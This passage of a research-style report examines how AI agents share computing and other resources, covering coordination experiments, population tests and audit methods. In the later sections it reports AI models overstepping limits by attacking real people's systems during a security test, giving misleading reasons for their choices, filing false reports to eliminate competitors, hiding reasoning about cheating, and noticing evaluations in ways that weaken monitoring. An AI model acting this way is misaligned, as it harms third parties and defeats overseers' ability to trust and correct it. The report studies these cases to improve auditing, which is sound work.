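| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might switch to that road | 95 min | About 96% stayed on one road |

With the warning, a typical day had 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other. The 47 each needed 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. If one of them had switched, the other road would have had 4 drivers and taken 26.4 minutes, a saving of 69 minutes. The split was therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but it lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs. In one run, agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road in 89% of their explanations. Each agent stayed off the emptier road to avoid a rush, but no rush came because the others stayed off it too.

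The warning helped when only some agents received it. In groups of 20, the average trip took 65 minutes when 5 agents were warned, compared with 71 when none were and 95 when all were. Unwarned agents saw yesterday's travel times, and about 70% of them took the less crowded road, compared with only 4% of warned agents. If 30% of the agents are warned, the expected share on that road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%.

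The warning's effect varied by model. It added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 Mini reason before answering cut the average trip under the warning to 70–75 minutes, but more reasoning does not reliably help. GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. If the 50 agents had chosen roads by coin toss, they would have averaged 60.8 minutes, less than under any of the four messages.

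### When people share the roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20. These groups averaged about 62 minutes both with yesterday's travel times and with the tip and warning. Some people consistently took the less crowded road and others consistently avoided it, so their habits roughly balanced out, whereas the agents had no such lasting differences.

Another 240 people played in mixed groups, all of which received the tip and the warning.

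| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

The agents kept avoiding the advertised road, and people increasingly took it. This split helped the whole group, since groups made up only of agents averaged about 96 minutes. But with 15 agents, the agents' trips took almost twice as long as people's, and no agent in any mixed group averaged less than an hour. With 10 agents, the group average was close to ideal, but the agents' and people's averages differed by 9 minutes.

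If each agent had been driving for a person, that person would have lost time because the agent kept leaving room that others didn't need. Due regard doesn't require leaving that much room, and users would have good reason to switch such an agent off.

### Nine jobs and two servers

Agents can also waste capacity by all accepting the same correct information. In the two-server experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine agents each have one job to finish, with one round left before the deadline. Server A can complete six jobs and server B two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

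min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

| Agents choosing A | Agents choosing B | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 + 2 = 7 |

Server A had recently recovered from a failure, and every agent saw a record of a successful job there. In a test of five models, four sent all or nearly all their jobs to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B and completed 4.88. When the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of succeeding there but would be certain to succeed at B. However, all nine are in this position, and if they all switched to B, only two jobs would finish.

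Agents that choose independently with the same probability can complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, which they do by choosing A about 74% of the time. They can't reliably complete eight because chance sometimes sends too many of them to one server. Telling the agents that nine were competing didn't raise their average to 7.40, and Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time.

The researchers then added a random number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one.

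| Average jobs completed | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns used the same set of numbers and differed only in how the researchers assigned them. Sol chose A almost equally often in both, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. Its choices varied within each group when the numbers differed, but whole groups made the same choice when they shared a number.

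Haiku did not use the numbers until it had an explicit rule to choose B if its number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Haiku and Sol both followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, slightly above 7.40 because of the particular numbers they drew. The rule did not help Luna. In the five-model test, Opus 5.5 refused to answer a third of the time when its prompt contained an unexplained number. A developer would therefore have to test this remedy on each model.

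Identical choices aren't always wasteful. If only six jobs were waiting, or if there were a second round before the deadline, all the agents could start with A and lose nothing.

### Why similar agents choose alike

Copies of one model that receive the same information choose each option with the same probability. If that probability is close to 100%, they all do the same thing. Asking each copy to consider the others may not help, because the copies tend to reach the same conclusion about what the others will do. When the copies chose between roads, this kept nearly all of them off the emptier one. Agents can spread out only if something differs between them, such as their roles, their information or a random number. Radios, for example, each wait a random time before transmitting.

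Such differences can disappear by accident. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in something, when the ideal was for a third to do so. Each prompt contained a long identification code. When the four had different codes, groups of GPT-6 Sol agents did about as well as agents choosing independently at random. When all four had the same code, 91% of groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% expected by chance.

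The agents had mostly treated the code as a number and taken part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. On average, they took part about as often as they should have in both cases, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed a problem. Even when the agents were told to choose at random and independently, 61% of the groups that shared a code were unanimous. It is safer to have ordinary software draw a fresh random number for each agent.

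Random choice is also a useful minimum standard. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's tests, agents that picked moves at random deadlocked in 13% of runs, less often than any of the five language models, though the difference from the best model could be chance. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) examines small groups that share a limited capacity. If four agents share a resource that can serve two, and each uses it with probability one half, they overload it 31% of the time. Larger language models overloaded the resource 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, though the experiments also differed in ways other than model size.

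There is only weak evidence that mixing models makes agents differ. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents repeatedly chose between two sides. Those on the less popular side gained a point, and the rest lost one. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent did slightly better than its ten weaker neighbours. When there were six Pro agents, each scored 0.33 points per round less than the weaker agents, because the six often chose the same side. Chong and colleagues ran each setting only one to three times.

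A population that mixes different developers' models needs its own test. Such models can also make similar choices. GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models agreed on 91–95% of choices when Ezaki and colleagues showed them the same codes. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that diversity among models increased overload when resources were scarce.

### Groups of hundreds

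Most of these experiments used fewer than 60 agents because every decision requires a call to a language model. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model to write a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. The programs could play thousands of games, in groups of up to 256, without further calls to the model. The models wrote half of the programs when prompted to serve the group and half when prompted to serve their own interests.

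In one game, players shared a resource that regrows unless they take too much. In groups of four, strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in any mix of considerate and selfish strategies. In groups of 64, even strategies written entirely to serve the group achieved only about half of the possible total. A test with only five agents, like the GovSim fishery simulation, could have missed this drop in performance.

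Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows where the population settled in the game with the regrowing resource and in a game where players could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone.

| Game and group size | Users with a considerate agent | Share of the possible welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Regrowing resource, groups of 4 | 56% | 91% |
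| Regrowing resource, groups of 64 | 19% | 15% |
| Common fund, groups of 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Common fund, groups of 64 | 11% | 4% |

In small groups, chance sometimes brings several considerate agents together, and they do so well that other users adopt their attitude. A group of 64 almost always includes selfish agents, which take advantage of the considerate ones and earn more. This supports the objection by Reid and colleagues that restraint loses out over time. But the simulation lets users change their agent's attitude freely and assumes that they care only about earnings. A developer that builds restraint into the model can prevent its own users from freely changing their agent's attitude.

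### How to run a population test

A developer could combine the methods of these studies in six steps:

1. **Set the comparisons.** Run the other users without the agent under test to get their solo baseline. Then run an established agent in its place with the same work, a coordinator that serves everyone, and, for simple choices, agents that choose at random.
2. **Vary the group size.** Use groups of 4, 16 and 64, for example, and increase the capacity in proportion. Otherwise a larger group also means a scarcer resource, and the test can't separate the two.
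3. **Vary the mixture.** Start with one copy of the agent among others and increase its share until the group consists only of copies. Repeat this with other developers' models, some greedy agents and, if people will use the resource, people.
4. **Vary what the agents share.** Change the status reports, warnings and identification codes, and allow messages in some runs but not others. Give some groups identical information and others different information.
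5. **Repeat whole runs.** Fifty agents in one run influence each other, so they amount to one observation of the group. Even if 20 runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%.
6. **Report the costs by party.** List completed work and delays separately for each user, each model, and people with and without agents. Count the times an agent interfered with somebody else's work without consent.

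The wording of shared information needs particular attention in the fourth step. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents move around a circle after reading about the others' positions. GPT agents synchronized in every group that read numerical summaries and in none that read histograms. Claude agents did the reverse when the influence between agents was strong. Even a redesigned status page may therefore be reason to repeat the test.

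The established agent in the first step helps separate the harm an agent does from ordinary crowding. Suppose the other users finish 30 jobs when the new agent is absent, 24 when an established agent does the new agent's work, and 18 when the new agent does it. They finish 12 fewer jobs with the new agent present, but they would also lose 6 of those with the established agent, so the new agent's designer needs to explain the other 6.

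To pass, the agent should bring the group's total close to the coordinator's without imposing much more on any party than an ordinary neighbour would. A single score for evenness, such as Jain's index, can't show who lost. The agent should also use spare capacity, since always holding back would fail its user even if it did its neighbours no harm.

One run of the 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to release takes about 3.4 billion tokens with a team of Opus 5 agents that can exchange messages. Running every arrangement one after another takes about 370 hours. To run fewer full tests, a developer could first test coded strategies in groups of hundreds, then run real agents at the sizes where problems appeared. Tests of coded strategies would not show whether real agents stand by, or place orders before reading their messages, so the real agents also need some runs at sizes where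 the coded strategies did well.

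## Auditing whether an agent showed due regard

An auditor reviewing an agent's night on a shared machine needs to find out how much it harmed other users, how much care it took, and whether it behaves the same way over many nights. A careful agent can still cause harm, but because due regard is an obligation of conduct, the verdict depends on the agent's care. The auditor also has to measure the harm to decide which nights to examine more closely and to check whether the agent's own estimates were accurate.

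### Measuring what the others lost

The solo baseline is harder to get after the event than in a test, because nobody can rerun the same night without the agent. The best substitute is usually to replay the recorded jobs in a simulator with the agent's jobs removed. Without a simulator, the operator can keep the agent off the machine on some nights chosen at random. If the operator picked only quiet nights, the others sharing the machine would seem to do better without the agent than they really do.

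Auditors may want a single number for the whole group. The usual choice is Jain's fairness index, which comes from *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*:

f = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / [n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)]

n is the number of users and each x is one user's result. If two users get 90 and 10 megabits per second, the index is 100² / [2 × (8,100 + 100)], or 0.61. The index is 1 when everybody gets the same and 1/n when one user gets everything. If some users share equally and the rest get nothing, it equals the fraction of users who get something. For example, the index is 0.10 if 10 people out of 100 get $2 each and the rest get nothing.

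The index is easy to read but is poor evidence of the harm an agent did. In this invented example, an agent joins four other users, and each result is a percentage of that user's solo baseline.

| What the agent does | Results of the four others | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1.00 |
| Halves everyone's results | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 1.00 |
| Takes a little from two users and a lot from a third | 100, 90, 90, 40 | 0.92 |
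| Shuts one user out | 100, 100, 100, 0 | 0.75 |

The index measures only how even the results are, so halving everyone's results leaves a perfect score unchanged. It also becomes less sensitive to harm to one user as the group grows. If one of 100 users is shut out completely and the other 99 get equal results, the index is still 0.99.

Raw results also leave out what each user wanted. The 90–10 split is harmless if the second user needed only 10. The remedy in the original paper is to divide what each user got by what that user asked for, counting anything above 1 as 1. Both users then score 1, and the index for the pair is also 1. But this rewards users who exaggerate their needs. It is safer to report each user's harm separately and use the index, if at all, as a supplement.

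An audit of a few ordinary nights can miss the conditions in which an agent does the most harm. Ware and colleagues built a tool for network algorithms that searches for the settings and workloads in which one algorithm harms another most. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the worst cases found so far. In 300 experiments, it found harm about as severe as a systematic sweep found in 3,500. An auditor with a simulated machine could search in the same way for the nights when an agent does the most harm.

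### A checklist for conduct

An auditor can turn the Chagos factors and the duty to consult into questions about what an agent did. Each question is useful only if someone kept the records needed to answer it.

| Question | What a careful agent does | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did it notice a possible conflict? | Checks who is using or waiting for the resource, before starting and during the work | The time of every check, and a copy of what the status page showed |
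| Did it estimate its effect on the others? | Works out roughly what they would lose, allowing for urgent work | The estimate, when the agent made it and the data behind it |
| Did it weigh its own task honestly? | Uses its user's real deadline and priorities | The user's instructions, and any urgency the agent claimed |
| Did it consider a less harmful alternative? | Compares a smaller amount, a later time or another machine | The options and the reason for the choice |
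| Did it give notice where possible? | Warns those it expects to affect, early enough for them to respond | Messages, and which channels were open |
| Did it control what it had started? | Limits its helper programs and cuts back when conditions change | Start and stop times for every job and helper |

The auditor has to consider what the agent could have found out as well as what it knew. Otherwise an agent that never looked at the queue could never be at fault. The operator therefore needs to save the contents of the status page even when the agent doesn't open it.

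Hindsight causes the opposite error, because a decision looks worse once people know it ended badly. One safeguard is to have someone judge the agent's conduct from the records up to the moment of decision, before learning the outcome.

Counting completed checklist items is not enough to judge whether an agent showed due regard. An agent with no way to contact the others can't give notice, and an agent on an empty machine has little to do beyond checking that it is empty. But an agent could also note every night that it had considered running fewer jobs and then run them all. If it expected a large loss for others and went ahead with a routine task anyway, it failed to balance the interests, even if its notes are complete.

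When the agent did fail, the records should also help explain why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Suppose an agent starts 60 jobs without noticing that the queue is full. The software around the model may have cut off the end of the status message, which is a system factor that the developer has to fix. The status page may have been down, which is a contextual factor that the operator has to fix. Or the agent may have received the full message and misread it, which is a cognitive error that more training may help with.

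To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. They want developers and deployers to keep such material and give it to investigators on request.

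### An invented audit of two nights

In this invented case, a map company's agent shares a machine with three research teams from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m., and nobody has assigned shares. On a normal night the teams submit 40 jobs, all of which would finish without the agent. The agent has 60 jobs. Running all 60 would keep about 12 of the teams' jobs from finishing, compared with about 1 if it ran 24.

| | Monday | Friday |
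|---|---|---|
| Jobs the teams submitted | 40 | 10 |
| Would have finished without the agent | 34 | 10 |
| Finished with the agent | 28 | 10 |
| Harm | 18% | 0% |
| Checks of the queue | Before starting, then every 15 minutes | None |
| Estimated loss to the teams | 1 job | No estimate |
| Alternatives considered | Running 60 jobs, 24 jobs or none | None |
| Notice to the teams | Posted at 8 p.m. | None |
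| Jobs the agent started | 24 | 60 |

On Monday a cooling fault slowed the machine from 1 a.m. The status page first reported it at 3 a.m., and the agent paused its remaining jobs ten minutes later. A replay with the fault but without the agent shows that the teams would have finished 34 jobs. They finished 28, so the agent kept them from finishing 6, a harm of 6/34, or about 18%. An auditor who instead compared Monday with a normal night, when the teams finish 40 jobs, would calculate a harm of (40 − 28) / 40, or 30%, because that comparison also counts the 6 jobs lost to the fault alone.

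The agent showed due regard on Monday because its estimate was reasonable at 8 p.m. and it reacted quickly to the fault. The operator might still give the teams some of the map company's time on Tuesday, since it can make up for their loss without blaming anyone.

On Friday the agent's 60 jobs harmed nobody only because two of the teams happened to be on holiday, which the agent did not know. On a normal night, the same conduct would have made the teams lose about 30% of their jobs. The agent therefore failed to show due regard on Friday. An audit based only on harm would have reversed both verdicts.

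The auditor then reads the records of 30 nights. The agent checked the queue on 26 of them. All four lapses fell among the six nights when its user had set a deadline for the next morning. If the lapses were scattered at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,800. The agent evidently tends to skip the check when it has a deadline. The developer could fix this by changing the software that launches jobs so that it blocks them until the agent has read the queue.

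An auditor can also use a long record to check the agent's estimates. On the 25 nights it checked the queue, not counting Monday, the agent predicted that the teams would lose 25 jobs in total. They lost 27, so its estimates were sound. If they had lost 60, the repeated error in the agent's own favour would have been evidence of carelessness, even if no single estimate looked unreasonable.

### What a developer does after a failure

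In *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, Philip, Seshan and colleagues propose a similar audit for the companies behind internet services. They note that no congestion control algorithm divides a link fairly in every situation, so a bad result doesn't prove bad faith. They would judge a company leniently if its algorithm turns out to harm other traffic, but harshly if it learns of the problem and doesn't fix it.

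Google changed its BBR algorithm soon after researchers showed how much bandwidth it took from other flows. The file-sharing service Mega had not fixed a similar problem when Philip and colleagues wrote. It leaves competing services little bandwidth, partly because it opens several connections to transfer one file.

The audit has three parts. A company states a goal for how its traffic should share a link, along with a worst case it will not tolerate, such as a competing service getting less than 25% of its fair share. It tests its software against competing traffic throughout development and keeps the results, so outsiders can see whether sharing improves or gets worse. It also promises to fix any breach of the worst-case limit within a set time, such as 180 days.

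These tests matter because a company can easily overlook the harm it does to others. Developers rewarded for faster page loads may release a change that slows everyone else's traffic without noticing. But each company picks its own limit and deadline, so a lax choice would make the audit easy to pass. For an AI agent, 180 days would also be far too long if a change to its instructions could fix the problem in an afternoon.

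### Reports from other agents

Other users of a resource are often the first to notice harm, so an operator could let those users' agents report misconduct. Ye and Steinhardt found that agents abuse such a reporting system to get rid of competitors, but their experiments also show how to make it more robust.

In the first of three simulated environments, 16 to 64 agents advertise products and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and simulated users pick the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fish in one lake, which starts with 3,000 fish and closes permanently if the stock falls below 100. Every agent receives written norms based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and can report others for breaking them.

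Half the agents in each run were bad. In some runs, these were the models trained on harmful advice and insecure code, and some of them reasoned that reporting the seller of a similar product would remove a competitor. In other runs, the bad agents had prompts telling them to win at all costs, and some of these prompts also hinted that they should misuse reports or ordered them to. In the fishery, the agents prompted to win filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

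The researchers compared five ways of handling reports in 12 settings, which combined the three environments with four kinds of bad agent. They scored each method by comparing how fast it removes agents that break norms with how fast it removes innocent ones. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better.

| Method | What the system does with a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
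|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | Has a small language model check the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | Checks it, and removes the reporter if it is false | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Weighs it by the reporter's reliability before checking | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | Does the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

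Backfire did best in five of the six settings where prompts suggested or ordered false reporting. But it removes honest agents for a single mistake, and in one setting it did worse than random removal. EscRepVote responds to a false report by reducing the weight of that agent's later reports, never by removing the agent. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, so it is the safest choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

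Its reliability score is

reliability = (2 + accurate reports) / (3 + accurate reports + penalty for false reports)

In RepVote, each false report adds 1 to the penalty. A dishonest agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. Counting each false report three times lowers the score, but the score still levels off. In EscRepVote with a multiplier of 3, the first false report adds 3 to the penalty, the second adds 6, the third adds 9, and so on.

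| Reporter's record | Each false report costs 1 | Each costs 3 | Costs rise: 3, 6, 9… |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 accurate, 1 false | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 accurate, 5 false | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 20 accurate, 20 false | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

With rising penalties for false reports, an agent that makes one mistake in eleven reports keeps most of its influence, while an agent whose reports are half false soon loses almost all of it. The system checks a report once the reliability scores behind it add up to 0.67, so an unreliable agent can't trigger a check with a single report. With this rule, EscRepVote used less computing for checks than the Checked method in 8 of the 12 settings.

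Every agent in the simulations is either good or bad, and none tries to trick the small model that checks reports. Reliability scores also don't help when harm goes unreported. A user who doesn't know why a job failed will not report anyone, so operators still have to look for harm themselves.

### Language models as judges

A person can't read the records of every agent on every night, so Ye and Steinhardt used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to decide which agents had broken a norm. They compared its verdicts with those of a more expensive model, GPT-5.4, that read the full records. The verdicts matched for 88.8% of agents in the advertising simulation, 80.8% in the chatbot simulation and 81.5% in the fishery simulation.

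In most disagreements, the cheaper judge missed an agent that the more expensive judge flagged as guilty. It missed 20–24% of these agents, but the more expensive judge agreed with 88–97% of its guilty verdicts. A cheap judge of this kind is therefore better at picking out cases for closer study than at clearing agents.

Two models can agree and both be wrong, especially when both come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. The study did not measure how well the models agreed with people. Due regard is probably harder to judge than most of these norms, because whether 24 jobs was a reasonable number depends on what everyone else needed. An auditor could let a model answer the factual questions on the checklist, such as whether the agent read the queue before it started, and have people judge, in a sample of cases, how well the agent balanced its needs against others'.

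### Stated reasons and suspected tests

An agent's written reasoning can show that it considered the others, but the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Cassel and colleagues, for instance, found that a model shared less with agents labelled as another company's, but usually said it refused because it needed to focus on its task.

A more serious case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Claude Mythos 5 attacked the systems of real people during a security test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An agent's statements about harming other users are therefore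 weak evidence of whether it will do so and, afterwards, of why it did.

Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when an agent's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Training can make this worse. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for thinking about cheating led them to hide it. A developer who wants to use an agent's reasoning in audits should therefore avoid rewarding the agent for reasoning that merely sounds considerate.

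Agents may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research.

An agent that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic's own audit used tools that read a model's internal activity, and linked such suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

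The simplest precaution when auditing due regard is to compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work. If the map company's agent read the queue on every test night but on only 26 of 30 real ones, auditors should use the figure from the real nights. Auditing is also easier when the resource is shared, because the operator's meters record how much an agent used, regardless of what the agent writes about it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide. An agent would struggle to conceal 60 jobs run on somebody else's machine.

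### Harm too thin for one log

An agent can do considerable harm without hurting anyone noticeably. Suppose 2,500 people each run one job a night on a service, and each job takes about an hour, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes from night to night. An agent that adds one minute to every job delays users by a total of nearly 42 hours a night. No user could detect an extra minute amid that variation, so nobody would complain.

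The operator could detect it by averaging. If the users' times vary independently, comparing one night with the agent and one without gives a standard error of

10 × √(2 / 2,500) ≈ 0.28 minutes

The extra minute is about 3.5 times this, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But a busy night slows everyone down together, so the operator would need to compare many nights of each kind.

Harm can be spread across many agents as well as many victims. If 50 agents from one developer each add a minute, jobs take nearly twice as long, but an audit of any single agent finds only a one-minute delay. The auditor should therefore also run the replay with all of a developer's or user's agents removed at once. This also catches the earlier case of the overloaded server, which still crashes when only one agent is removed.

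To group agents in this way, the auditor has to know whose they are. Chan and colleagues propose *identity binding*, which means verifying a person or company's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only to authorised parties. Peer reporting also needs identity binding, because otherwise an agent whose reliability had fallen to 0.03 could return under a new name and start again at 0.67.

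### Who can require an audit

The resource's operator, the agent's developer and a regulator each have part of what an audit needs.

| | Can see | Can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everyone's use of its own resource | Make records a condition of access | May earn more when agents use more |
| Developer | The agent's reasoning, and its behaviour on many resources | Change the agent | Judges its own product |
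| Regulator | What it can compel others to hand over | Impose duties on all of them | Slow, and usually acts only after serious harm |

The operator is best placed to run routine audits because it can measure harm to all its users and can pause an agent to establish a baseline. But it can't see why the agent acted as it did, so the developer has to keep a record of its reasons.

A developer's audit of its own agent is more convincing when someone else audits the agent too. After the security test, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day that AISI published its independent investigation. Readers could compare the two accounts, though few delayed jobs will justify two investigations.

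When a resource has no operator, as with orbits, a regulator can require records when it grants a licence, much as US regulators obtain SpaceX's counts of avoidance manoeuvres. For internet traffic, Philip and colleagues doubt that regulators need to step in yet, because the worst conflicts remain hypothetical. They add that competitors have a strong interest in checking each other's behaviour. Complaints from competitors would be useful, but the false reports in the simulations are a reason not to let competitors judge whether an agent showed due regard.

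Existing rules cover only part of this. The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping and incident reporting for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. According to Cobalt, another law firm, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products as safety components. The amendment also makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive reports of serious incidents, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

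An agent that only crowds a shared computer would probably not count as high-risk, and the harm it does, such as making twelve research jobs miss a deadline, would seldom count as an incident. Ezell and colleagues use the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

For ordinary shared resources, the most practical place for audit duties is therefore the operator's terms of access. An operator could require every agent to identify the person or company behind it, and require the developer to keep the records on the checklist for a fixed period. The new code for autonomous ships already requires records that can reconstruct a ship's automated decisions to be kept for at least 30 days. With a month of records, an auditor could have noticed that the map company's agent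 skipped the queue check only on nights when it had a deadline.
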